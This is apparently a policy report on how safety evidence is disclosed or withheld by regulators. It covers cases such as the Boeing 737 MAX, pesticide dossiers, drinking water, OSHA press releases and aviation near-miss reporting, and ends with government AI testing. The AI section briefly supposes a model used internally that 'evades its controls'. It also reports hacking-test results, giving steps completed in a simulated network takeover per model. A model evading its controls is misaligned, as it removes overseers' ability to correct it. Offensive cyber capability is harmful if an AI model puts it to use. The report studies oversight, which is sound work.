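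After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA sent airlines an emergency directive and let the aircraft keep flying. It did not publish its risk estimate. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. Good Morning America reported that the House Transportation Committee concluded Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash.

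Publishing the FAA's estimate might have prevented the second crash, which killed 157 people. Airlines, pilots' unions and foreign regulators would have seen that the FAA expected more deaths, and some could have grounded the aircraft on their own authority, as China and the European Union did after the second crash, before the United States acted. Publication could not have prevented the first crash, of the Lion Air flight, because the FAA made the estimate only afterwards. If Boeing had fully explained MCAS to the FAA before approval, the FAA might have required a safer design or better training and prevented both crashes, which killed 346 people in total.

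A fuller submission would have given FAA officials a better chance to find the flaw in MCAS, but they would still have had to read it, share it with the right colleagues and resist pressure to approve the aircraft on schedule. Some FAA staff already knew about the more powerful MCAS and did not stop it. In 2021, the inspector general found that the agency still had weaknesses in its certification process and made 14 recommendations, as Gates (2021) reported in The Seattle Times.

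#### How the criminal case ended

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer prosecution. Of the $2.5 billion settlement, $243.6 million was a criminal penalty, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for victims' families, according to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*.

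In May 2024, the Justice Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms of the plea that December (Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*). In May 2025, the two sides signed a new agreement under which the department would drop the charge. Boeing promised to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor (Fortune, 2025).

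Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He said he had no authority to reject the deal, even though it "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers (Insurance Journal, 2026). Victims' families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*. In May, the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). The prosecution ended without a trial or a conviction.

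In one of the civil cases, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian Airlines crash, heard Boeing accept full responsibility in open court in August 2026 (Finn (2026), in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*).

### How missing evidence does harm

A regulator that lacks evidence can reason correctly and still reach the wrong decision. Officials set pesticide limits for humans well below the highest dose that caused no harm in a relevant animal study. For pyridaben, another of the pesticides in Mie and Rudén's comparison, the EU bases its limit for a single day's intake on a dose of 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. In the study missing from the EU dossier, the EPA found that rat offspring were unharmed only up to 2.2 milligrams per kilogram. If EU officials adopted the lower dose and kept the same safety margin, the limit would fall by more than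 half.

The error then affects other people's decisions. FAA officials who did not know how powerful MCAS had become could not require training for it, so airlines flew the aircraft with unprepared pilots. The Fifth Circuit attributed both crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system. In the EU, national authorities rely on the central assessment of a pesticide when they decide which products to allow. A gap in one dossier can therefore affect decisions in many countries, and officials in each may be reassured by the others' approvals.

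Outside reviewers who work from the regulator's file also lack whatever is missing from it. If they confirm the regulator's conclusion, they may make matters worse, because people will treat the confirmation as independent evidence.

When a withheld study is discovered, people also have reason to doubt other approvals. If about a quarter of the dossiers in one comparison lacked a study, a reader who knows nothing else about a similar dossier has no good reason to assume it is complete. This suspicion also harms companies that disclosed everything, much as it harmed the honest sponsor in the four-test example. The evidence for a wider loss of trust is weaker than for the other harms, because none of these investigations measured public opinion before and after. However, the inspector general considered reforms at the FAA "vital to restore confidence", which suggests that officials took the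 problem seriously.

### How withheld evidence comes to light

In all five cases, the gap became visible only when someone had a source of information other than the company's submission.

| Case | What the submission contained | What exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Aprotinin | A safety review without the hospital study | The study's lead scientist |
| Pesticides | Dossiers without nine brain studies | US regulatory records |
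| Volkswagen | Passing laboratory results | Outside measurements on the road |
| Cruise | Crash reports without the dragging | Information from another agency |
| Boeing | No documents on the stronger MCAS | Investigations after a crash |

Publishing the submissions would not have revealed what was left out. In the pesticide case, EU summary dossiers were already public, but a reader could study one closely without learning that a test was missing. Mie and Rudén found the gaps by comparing the dossiers with records of the US studies, which were also available.

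Before the researchers made their comparison, officials had already found or requested four of the nine studies, including all three that contributed to decisions. The researchers alerted EFSA to the other five. The authorities' discoveries have probably mattered more so far because they came earlier, leaving time for an evaluation. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) explains in *Study on the transparent approval of plant protection products* (2023) that it generally checks foreign agencies' assessments for studies missing in the EU. EFSA staff and colleagues have since compiled their own collection, described in *European Food Safety Authority database for in vivo developmental neurotoxicity studies* (Mangas, Spilioti and colleagues, 2025).

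Comparing two regulators' files cannot reveal a study that neither received. If each regulator independently failed to receive 26% of all studies, about 7% (0.26²) would be missing from both files. The share could be higher if companies deliberately hide their worst results, because a company with a reason to deceive one regulator usually has a reason to deceive the other.

Insiders can quickly reveal evidence that exists nowhere else. The aprotinin study, for example, became public within days of the meeting. But this only works if somebody is willing to speak up and the company or an outsider listens. Boeing's engineers and test pilots raised concerns inside the company, but the key FAA officials still did not learn what they needed to know.

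Outsiders can test a product without relying on anybody's conscience, but they need access to it, money and a reason to look. Researchers can obtain a car and drive it on ordinary roads, whereas they could not easily have tested a 737 MAX in flight or gathered 67,000 hospital records themselves. Accident investigators can demand internal documents and interview staff, so they can often recover what a company left out. However, they usually start work after someone has died or been hurt.

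A register of planned tests could reveal gaps before an accident. Since March 2021, companies have had to notify EFSA of a new pesticide study by the time it starts, so officials can later ask for any missing results. But the rule does not cover older studies, which applicants for renewal generally rely on. Of the 318 conventional pesticide substances approved in the EU when Mie and Rudén wrote, only four had received their first approval in the previous five years.

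For the older studies, Mie and Rudén propose using lists that accredited laboratories already keep. Government inspectors can examine these lists during visits and could compare them with the dossiers to find studies that no regulator received. They also want public authorities to commission the tests and charge the companies for them, because a complete record can still contain badly designed studies. In one case, the EPA asked Bayer to test fenamidone on a strain of rat in which the chemical had seemed to affect brain weight, but Bayer submitted a study of a different strain.

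Penalties can also discourage concealment if companies expect to be caught. If hiding a study is worth $10 million to a company and the chance of discovery is one in five, a fine must exceed $50 million for concealment to lose money on average. GlaxoSmithKline accepted a criminal fine of about $243 million over the missing rosiglitazone data. By July 2023, no EU country was known to have fined a pesticide company for withholding a study. Cruise's federal penalties came to $2 million, or about $2,100 for each car it recalled, so the loss of its California permit was probably the stronger deterrent.

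## What happened when evidence was opened, and what confidentiality protects

Publishing a regulator's file can make products safer if companies behave better once the public sees what the regulator already knows, though it cannot reveal missing tests. Economists have looked for such improvements by comparing behaviour before and after a government released safety information. The main studies cover water suppliers, employers, restaurants and heart surgeons, and their results differ widely.

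### Drinking water

American water suppliers test their own water and must report any breach of the safety limits to the state. In 1996, Congress also required them to give customers an annual report listing the contaminants they detected and the violations they committed. The first reports, covering 1998, came out in 1999. The state already had the information, so the rule mainly changed what the public knew.

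Water suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones only had to make it available. The economists Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead compared the two groups in *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), a study of 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. If something else had improved the state's water, violations should have fallen among small suppliers too. Their summary of the study, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, reports that mailing cut large suppliers' violations by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%. Large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years, so the overall reduction means one fewer violation per supplier every five to seven years.

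In a national follow-up, *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (2022), Baker, Bennear and Olmstead used a freedom of information request to obtain records on 46,900 suppliers. They compared suppliers serving more than 500 people, which had to publish the report, with similar but smaller suppliers, which only had to provide it on request. The larger suppliers committed about 0.04 fewer health violations a year than expected from the comparison, a drop of about a third relative to their average of 0.12. The drop was immediate and lasted until the data ended in 2001. Having to mail the report or post it online made no consistent further difference.

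The national result has two weaknesses. In one version of the analysis, it disappeared when Baker and colleagues left out suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so the larger suppliers may account for much of the effect. The researchers also counted violations, some of which a supplier can avoid without cleaning its water. For example, if a rule allows bacteria in at most 5% of samples, a supplier that finds them in three of 50 has broken the rule, but ten more clean samples would bring the share down to 5%. In *Sampling out* (2009), Bennear and colleagues found evidence that Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples for this purpose. Checking for the same behaviour nationwide would require paper records from every state.

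It is also unclear why suppliers responded. Customers can put little commercial pressure on them, because nearly every supplier has a local monopoly and drinking accounts for only a few percent of the water it sells. Bennear and Olmstead first thought political pressure was the most likely explanation. They doubted that compiling the report had taught suppliers anything, since suppliers were already sending the same data to the state. If voters were applying the pressure, they would expect the effect to vary with customers' income, education or politics. The national study found no consistent variation, so they now think it more likely that suppliers improved their own procedures. Under either explanation, confidential reporting to the state had left some avoidable violations in place.

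An annual report comes too late for anyone to avoid the contaminated water. Urgent notices can help, but only if they are quick. Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions* describes research by the economist Marcus, who found that bottled water sales in North Carolina rose by 40% when suppliers told households about a less severe violation within a day. Later notices had no effect on sales.

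### Workplace safety

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces safety rules in American workplaces. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of these workplaces each year. In May 2009, OSHA told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce these thresholds, so employers had no reason to aim for a penalty just below them.

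In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used the threshold as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty of $41,000 is probably much like one with a penalty of $39,000, but is more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres.

Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the threshold than near those just below it. But OSHA did not apply its rule strictly, so crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of an actual press release, which is about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, a 73% drop from the usual 2.3.

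That estimate is imprecise, and Johnson's standard error is consistent with a true fall of only about 20%. Still, the effect persisted in many variants of the analysis and shrank with distance, as expected if local news was the cause. Across all workplaces in the sector within 50 kilometres, violations fell by about 0.7 per inspection. Workplaces in other sectors showed no change.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the effect of one press release. A 2017 draft of the paper put the figure at "at least 40", counting only the 20 or so inspected workplaces within five kilometres. The comparison depends heavily on how many neighbouring workplaces are counted, though even at the lower figure, publicity takes few resources for its effect. But OSHA still has to inspect a workplace before it can publicise the violations there, so press releases multiply the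 effect of inspections but cannot replace them.

The draft also reports fewer serious accidents. Near workplaces just above the threshold, there were 47% fewer inspections triggered by deaths or multiple hospitalisations. This is better evidence of a safety benefit than a count of violations, but it rests on few accidents, and a result this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time.

Where unions were strong, an OSHA press release cut violations within ten kilometres by about 1.8 per inspection, but it had no effect where unions were weak. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) describes Johnson's explanation, which is that bad publicity gives workers an argument for safer conditions, and employers take it seriously only where workers have bargaining power. A general fear of inspection does not explain the difference between places. If employers had used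 the press releases to learn which rules OSHA was enforcing, they would have fixed the faults named in the release first, but they improved just as much on other rules.

Customers can also apply pressure. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy cites a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after an OSHA press release described its violations. OSHA still issues such releases. In August 2026, it named a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that it accused of wilfully exposing workers to silica, and proposed fines of $496,000 (OSHA's *News Releases* (2026)).

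### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants letter-grade cards in January 1998. Many cities required restaurants to display the cards to customers, while elsewhere display was optional. The county's inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, and the cards let customers see the result as a single letter at the restaurant. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that customers had begun to respond to hygiene, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California.

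The fall in illness made the cards a standard example of successful disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. Officials or commentators cited the finding that illness had fallen in 61% of the adoption debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

Ho and colleagues had themselves believed that restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions in Los Angeles. While planning a trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they found that admissions fluctuated too much to detect even a 20% effect reliably. They went back to the Los Angeles figures, extended the hospital data from five years to 26, and collected records of salmonella cases going back to 1964. In the longer series, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south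 of the state shortly before the cards appeared. The main source seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch.

Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but no restaurant grades. Its salmonella rate fell at least as fast:

| Year | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
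| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

*Reported cases per 100,000 people, from Ho and colleagues.*

When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if those had introduced grades in 1998, they found the same apparent benefit. The method was also flawed because it used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a further comparison and assumed that these and food poisoning followed the same trend in the rest of California. When Ho and colleagues removed that assumption and added campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, the estimated fall in admissions shrank from about a quarter to about a tenth. Chance could easily explain a fall of that size, though a real benefit is still possible.

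In their published reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that there was a fall relative to California as a whole, but accept that it is not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles cards may have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is possible for restaurant chains, but it does not explain why salmonella began to fall before the cards existed, or why it fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998, whereas the recovery from the egg outbreak explains both.

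Nobody in this exchange disputed that kitchens scored better or that customers noticed. *Digitizing Disclosure* also suggests that customers respond to hygiene ratings when they are easy to see. It found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp in San Francisco reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and that a prominent warning reduced them by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to earn a second one. Higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens, because inspectors award the scores and a rise could reflect more lenient marking. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time, and that grades in San Diego drifted upwards.

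### Surgeons' report cards

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began to publish death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. The rates could help patients choose a better surgeon, but they also gave surgeons a reason to prefer healthier patients. Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, who each have a 2% risk of dying, and ten very sick ones, who each have a 15% risk. The expected death rate is 3.3%. The surgeon can lower it to 2%, without becoming more skilful, by turning away the ten very sick patients.

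New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on death rates after heart surgery. They adjusted the rates for patients' health to keep surgeons from avoiding the sickest, but a surgeon can see risks that the adjustment misses. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in the two states with those elsewhere. It found that surgeons and hospitals had shifted towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but costs rose overall and outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. The paper concluded that the cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

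The surgeons, the water suppliers that took extra samples and the lenient restaurant inspectors all improved a published number without necessarily improving safety. The harm was greatest in surgery because surgeons turned away people who needed the operation. A regulator that publishes a measure therefore needs to know the easiest way to improve it. OSHA's press releases may have worked better partly because inspectors, who had no stake in the result, decided what counted as a violation.

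### Opening whole files

The public can learn a regulator's conclusion from a grade or a death rate. European regulators have also published much of the underlying evidence so that outsiders can check the conclusion.

The European Medicines Agency adopted its policy on publishing clinical data in 2014, partly because researchers had long campaigned for the full trial reports on the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). It put the first reports online in October 2016. For each medicine the policy covers, the agency publishes the clinical study reports, with their protocols and statistical methods, and the company's summaries of them. It publishes these after the decision on the medicine, even if it refused the application or the company withdrew it. Anyone who registers can download the documents for non-commercial research.

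Companies must justify the redactions they propose, and the agency decides whether to accept them. It removes confidential commercial information and details that could identify patients. By the agency's count, its first year of publication covered 50 medicines and 1.3 million pages, and only about one page in 10,000 contained a commercial redaction. Readers downloaded documents about 80,000 times. Outsiders evidently wanted the reports, but these figures don't measure whether they found errors the agency had missed.

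The agency suspended most publication under the policy at the end of 2018, when Britain's departure from the EU forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for COVID-19 medicines, then resumed more widely in September 2023, starting with medicines that contain a new active substance. It left the publication of individual patient data for a later phase. Without those data, outsiders face the same limit as Nissen and Wolski did with rosiglitazone.

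Under the EU's law on food-safety evidence, passed in 2019 after a public dispute over glyphosate, EFSA publishes supporting studies earlier, while it is still assessing the product. The law applies to applications made since 27 March 2021 and covers pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops, among other products. EFSA also asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. Outsiders can then point out gaps in the evidence, such as the developmental studies that Mie and Rudén found missing, before officials make a decision.

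The law lets a company keep only certain information secret, mainly manufacturing processes, commercial relationships, sources of supply and the exact composition of a product, and the company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests. Even then, EFSA can release the information if people's health urgently requires it. Publication does not let a rival use the studies for its own application. The law is not retroactive, so the files on many pesticides still on sale in 2026 will open fully only as companies apply for renewal.

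### Trade secrets and misread data

The European record weakens the argument that safety evidence contains too many trade secrets to publish. If only one page in 10,000 needed a commercial redaction, most of what clinical reports contain is not a secret worth protecting. The EU's highest court took a similar view in January 2020, when it rejected appeals by PTC Therapeutics and MSD Animal Health. The companies wanted the law to presume that such reports were confidential, but the court held that a company must explain how releasing particular passages would harm it.

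This evidence applies to trial results more than to other parts of a file. A clinical report describes what happened to patients and contains little about how to make the drug. A report on a faulty device or faulty software may have to describe the design to explain the failure. Some reports also show how to defeat a safeguard, so publishing them is a security problem as well as a commercial one.

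Companies also warn that the public will misread raw data, and sometimes the data do need an expert to interpret them. The US Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of factories' hazardous emissions, is so large and complex that several state governments began to publish their own analyses of it, according to *Information Disclosure Policy* by Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp. A reader who compares factories by weight of emissions alone might choose to live near a small source of a very poisonous chemical rather than a large source of a mild one.

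The restaurant dispute is a better test of this warning, because the people who misread the data were skilled economists. They used accurate hospital figures, but five years of data were too few to reveal the outbreak, and governments relied on the mistaken conclusion for more than a decade. Other researchers then corrected it by obtaining more data. Ho and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the difficulty of getting hospital records. Restricting access to the data therefore helped the error persist, the opposite of what we would expect from the warning. A regulator can reduce misreading by publishing an explanation alongside the data, including the number of people who used the product without harm.

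### Near misses in aviation

The strongest case for confidentiality concerns evidence that exists only because somebody chose to report it. A company must submit the trials that a regulator requires. But if a pilot descends too early, notices the mistake and lands safely, nobody else may find out. The pilot has little reason to admit the mistake to an agency that can suspend their licence.

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction and descended too soon. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. That crew reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

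The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year, then asked the space agency NASA to run it, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has worked in much the same way since 1976:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member sends NASA an account of an unsafe event.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the reporter for details. If they see an urgent hazard, they alert the FAA or others who can fix it.
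3. NASA removes names and other identifying details and returns the part of the form that carries the reporter's identity, which also serves as proof of the report.
4. NASA puts a selection of the anonymous reports in a public database and describes recurring problems in a newsletter.

The reporter also gets limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that a pilot broke a rule, it will not impose a fine or suspend the licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The finding can stay on the pilot's record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

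People in aviation send the system roughly 100,000 reports a year and have sent more than two million in all. NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The reports have given investigators and researchers accounts of confusing charts, misheard instructions and exhausted crews that they could hardly have got any other way.

The programme's effect on accidents is much harder to establish. Flying in the United States has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted collision warnings, better simulators and systems that warn pilots of high ground during that time. The programme covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparison group like the small water suppliers or the workplaces just below OSHA's threshold. The reports also do not measure how often incidents happen. If reports of aircraft straying onto runways double, there may be twice as many incidents,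 or pilots may have become twice as willing to report them. Pilots also have more reason to report a mistake that a controller noticed, because that is when they are likely to need immunity.

The evidence that protecting people who report makes them more candid is stronger than the evidence that their candour has prevented any particular number of crashes. NASA's reporting system does not support keeping the content of safety reports secret, because it hides who made the mistake but publishes what happened. For most Tesla driver-assistance crashes, the public record names the company but withholds the account of the crash. Pilots who volunteer information risk losing their livelihoods, while a carmaker has to file its crash reports whether or not they stay confidential.

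### When to publish and when to protect

Publication did most good where the measure was simple, readers could act on it, and the sponsor could not easily improve its score without improving safety. OSHA's press releases in strongly unionised areas came closest to meeting these conditions. A full clinical file serves specialists, so it complements a short public warning but cannot replace it.

Evidence that people volunteer needs different treatment, because a promise of confidentiality may be the only way to get it. That promise should protect the reporter's identity and, within limits, prevent punishment. It need not cover the event itself unless the event would identify the reporter, an exception that matters in small industries. Thousands of pilots could have sent an anonymous account of a rushed landing, but if only one company runs driverless cars in a city, readers can identify it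 even when its name is removed from a crash report. A regulator in such an industry may have to delay publication, combine several incidents in one account, or rely on mandatory reports, which do not depend on people's willingness to come forward.

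## AI test results given to governments and withheld from the public

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so removing a developer's name from a test report rarely hides who it is. Developers send governments documents about their models, as drug sponsors do for drugs, and some also let officials test the models themselves. Officials who run their own tests do not have to trust the developer to report a bad result. But they find only what they have the time and skill to look for, and the developer still knows more about how the model behaved during months of training and internal use.

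### What the rules send to each audience

| Rule | What the public gets | What only the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A safety framework | Incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice | At most, summaries of the framework and model report | The full framework and model report |
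| US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Nothing | Early access to the model, and the results of classified tests |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, which is broadly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of those risks, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

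A developer does not have to publish a report until it makes a model available to others. It can use the model internally for months before that, which can be dangerous if the model evades its controls or is stolen. SB 53 therefore requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

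Even the state gets only a summary of these assessments. The FDA could read the failed antidepressant trials itself, but the California office depends on what the developer chooses to include. The office is fully informed only if the summary contains everything that could change a decision, which it cannot easily check.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. By the time a signatory releases one of its most advanced models, it must give the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, a full report on the risks it found and its reasons for accepting them. The report includes random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can check whether the developer scored the tests fairly.

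Signatories publish at most a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The AI Office could also receive incomplete reports, because a signatory may redact its report where national security law requires it. If the US government classified its test results for an American model, the developer could lawfully leave them out. The AI Office would then know less than American officials about a model on sale in Europe.

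New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. In Congress, three major bills or drafts were pending in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and one would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers would give the government more information, but would not by themselves make any of it public.

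### How American test results became secret

American officials used to publish test results for named American models. Under President Biden, leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. In late 2024, that division and its British counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

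The division became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 it had been renamed again, to CAISSI. Under President Trump, its published evaluations mostly covered Chinese models that anyone could download. For example, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* reported that the model was the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but trailed leading American models.

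On 5 May 2026, the US government announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST (2026), CAISI's parent institute, said that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Such tests show what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, so the results may be more alarming than anything an ordinary customer sees. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the description of the agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

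#### The executive order and the halt on reports

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects government secrets, determines which models qualify.

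The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order provides for confidentiality and nondisclosure, and states that it creates no compulsory licensing. Its tests cover only hacking, not help with biological weapons or models that escape human control.

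A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes the instruction as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews powerful models and how much the public sees.

The halt was partial. On 23 July, CAISI and the British institute published a joint assessment of another Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 24 November, CAISI asked for public comments on draft guidance for evaluations, as announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI.) CAISI still publishes some methods, but it has largely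 stopped publishing results regularly.

The government can act on evidence that outsiders have not seen. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a Commerce Department directive on 12 June led within 90 minutes to the worldwide suspension of public access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department relied on export controls, which it had never used for this purpose. Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of trusted partners, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. By September it had published neither the partners' names nor its reasons for choosing them.

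This episode complicates the government's description of its testing as voluntary. CAISI cannot block a model, but another part of the same department can. A developer deciding whether to join the framework, and its customers, would want to know whether its test results might lead to another such directive.

#### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, the White House announced that its AI framework was complete but declined to disclose the contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government had classified the benchmarks and thresholds but not the framework itself. An official said being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details.

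Accounts differ on what the companies knew beforehand. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing on 4 August. Both could be true if the final version differed from the draft. Either way, large developers had a chance to learn the rules, and smaller ones did not. In September, Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

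Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed freedom of information requests with four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the government cannot argue that releasing the records would expose those tests.

*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that by mid-September the government had released 132 pages, which revealed the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions but almost nothing about the policy. The two sides reached an agreement that month. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

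The Freedom of Information Act has no exemption that clearly covers a finished, unclassified framework. The national security exemption applies only to classified information. The commercial exemption covers information the government obtained from somebody else, such as a developer's test results, but not rules officials wrote themselves. The exemption for internal memoranda fits drafts and advice better than a policy agencies already apply to companies.

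Developers' own results will be harder to obtain, because the order lets the government promise to keep them confidential. NHTSA routinely granted Tesla's requests for secrecy, which helped keep the company's crash narratives private when a newspaper sued. The same could happen with AI if agencies promise developers confidentiality for every result, including those that pose no danger.

#### CAISI's move towards the White House

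CAISI also lost much of its leadership in 2026. The White House removed one director in April, four days after he started, and his successor resigned in July. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited six months earlier to help manage CAISI.

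On 8 November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

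None of these reports shows that anyone changed a test result. But if someone did, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, because they could not compare the published conclusion with the testers' report. Publishing the testers' reports regularly would protect CAISI's staff as well as the public, because outsiders could see changes in tone or method from one report to the next.

### What Britain publishes

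The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends largely on developers' cooperation, but publishes more. Its Frontier AI Trends Report pools results from many models to show how fast their abilities are growing. AISI has also published hacking test results for two named Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the hacking test results AISI published in spring 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an American model whose files are not public.

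One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company's computer network. It has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The published results make it possible to compare several models:

| Model | Average steps completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | Not given |
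| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Leading American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 in 10 for the best two |

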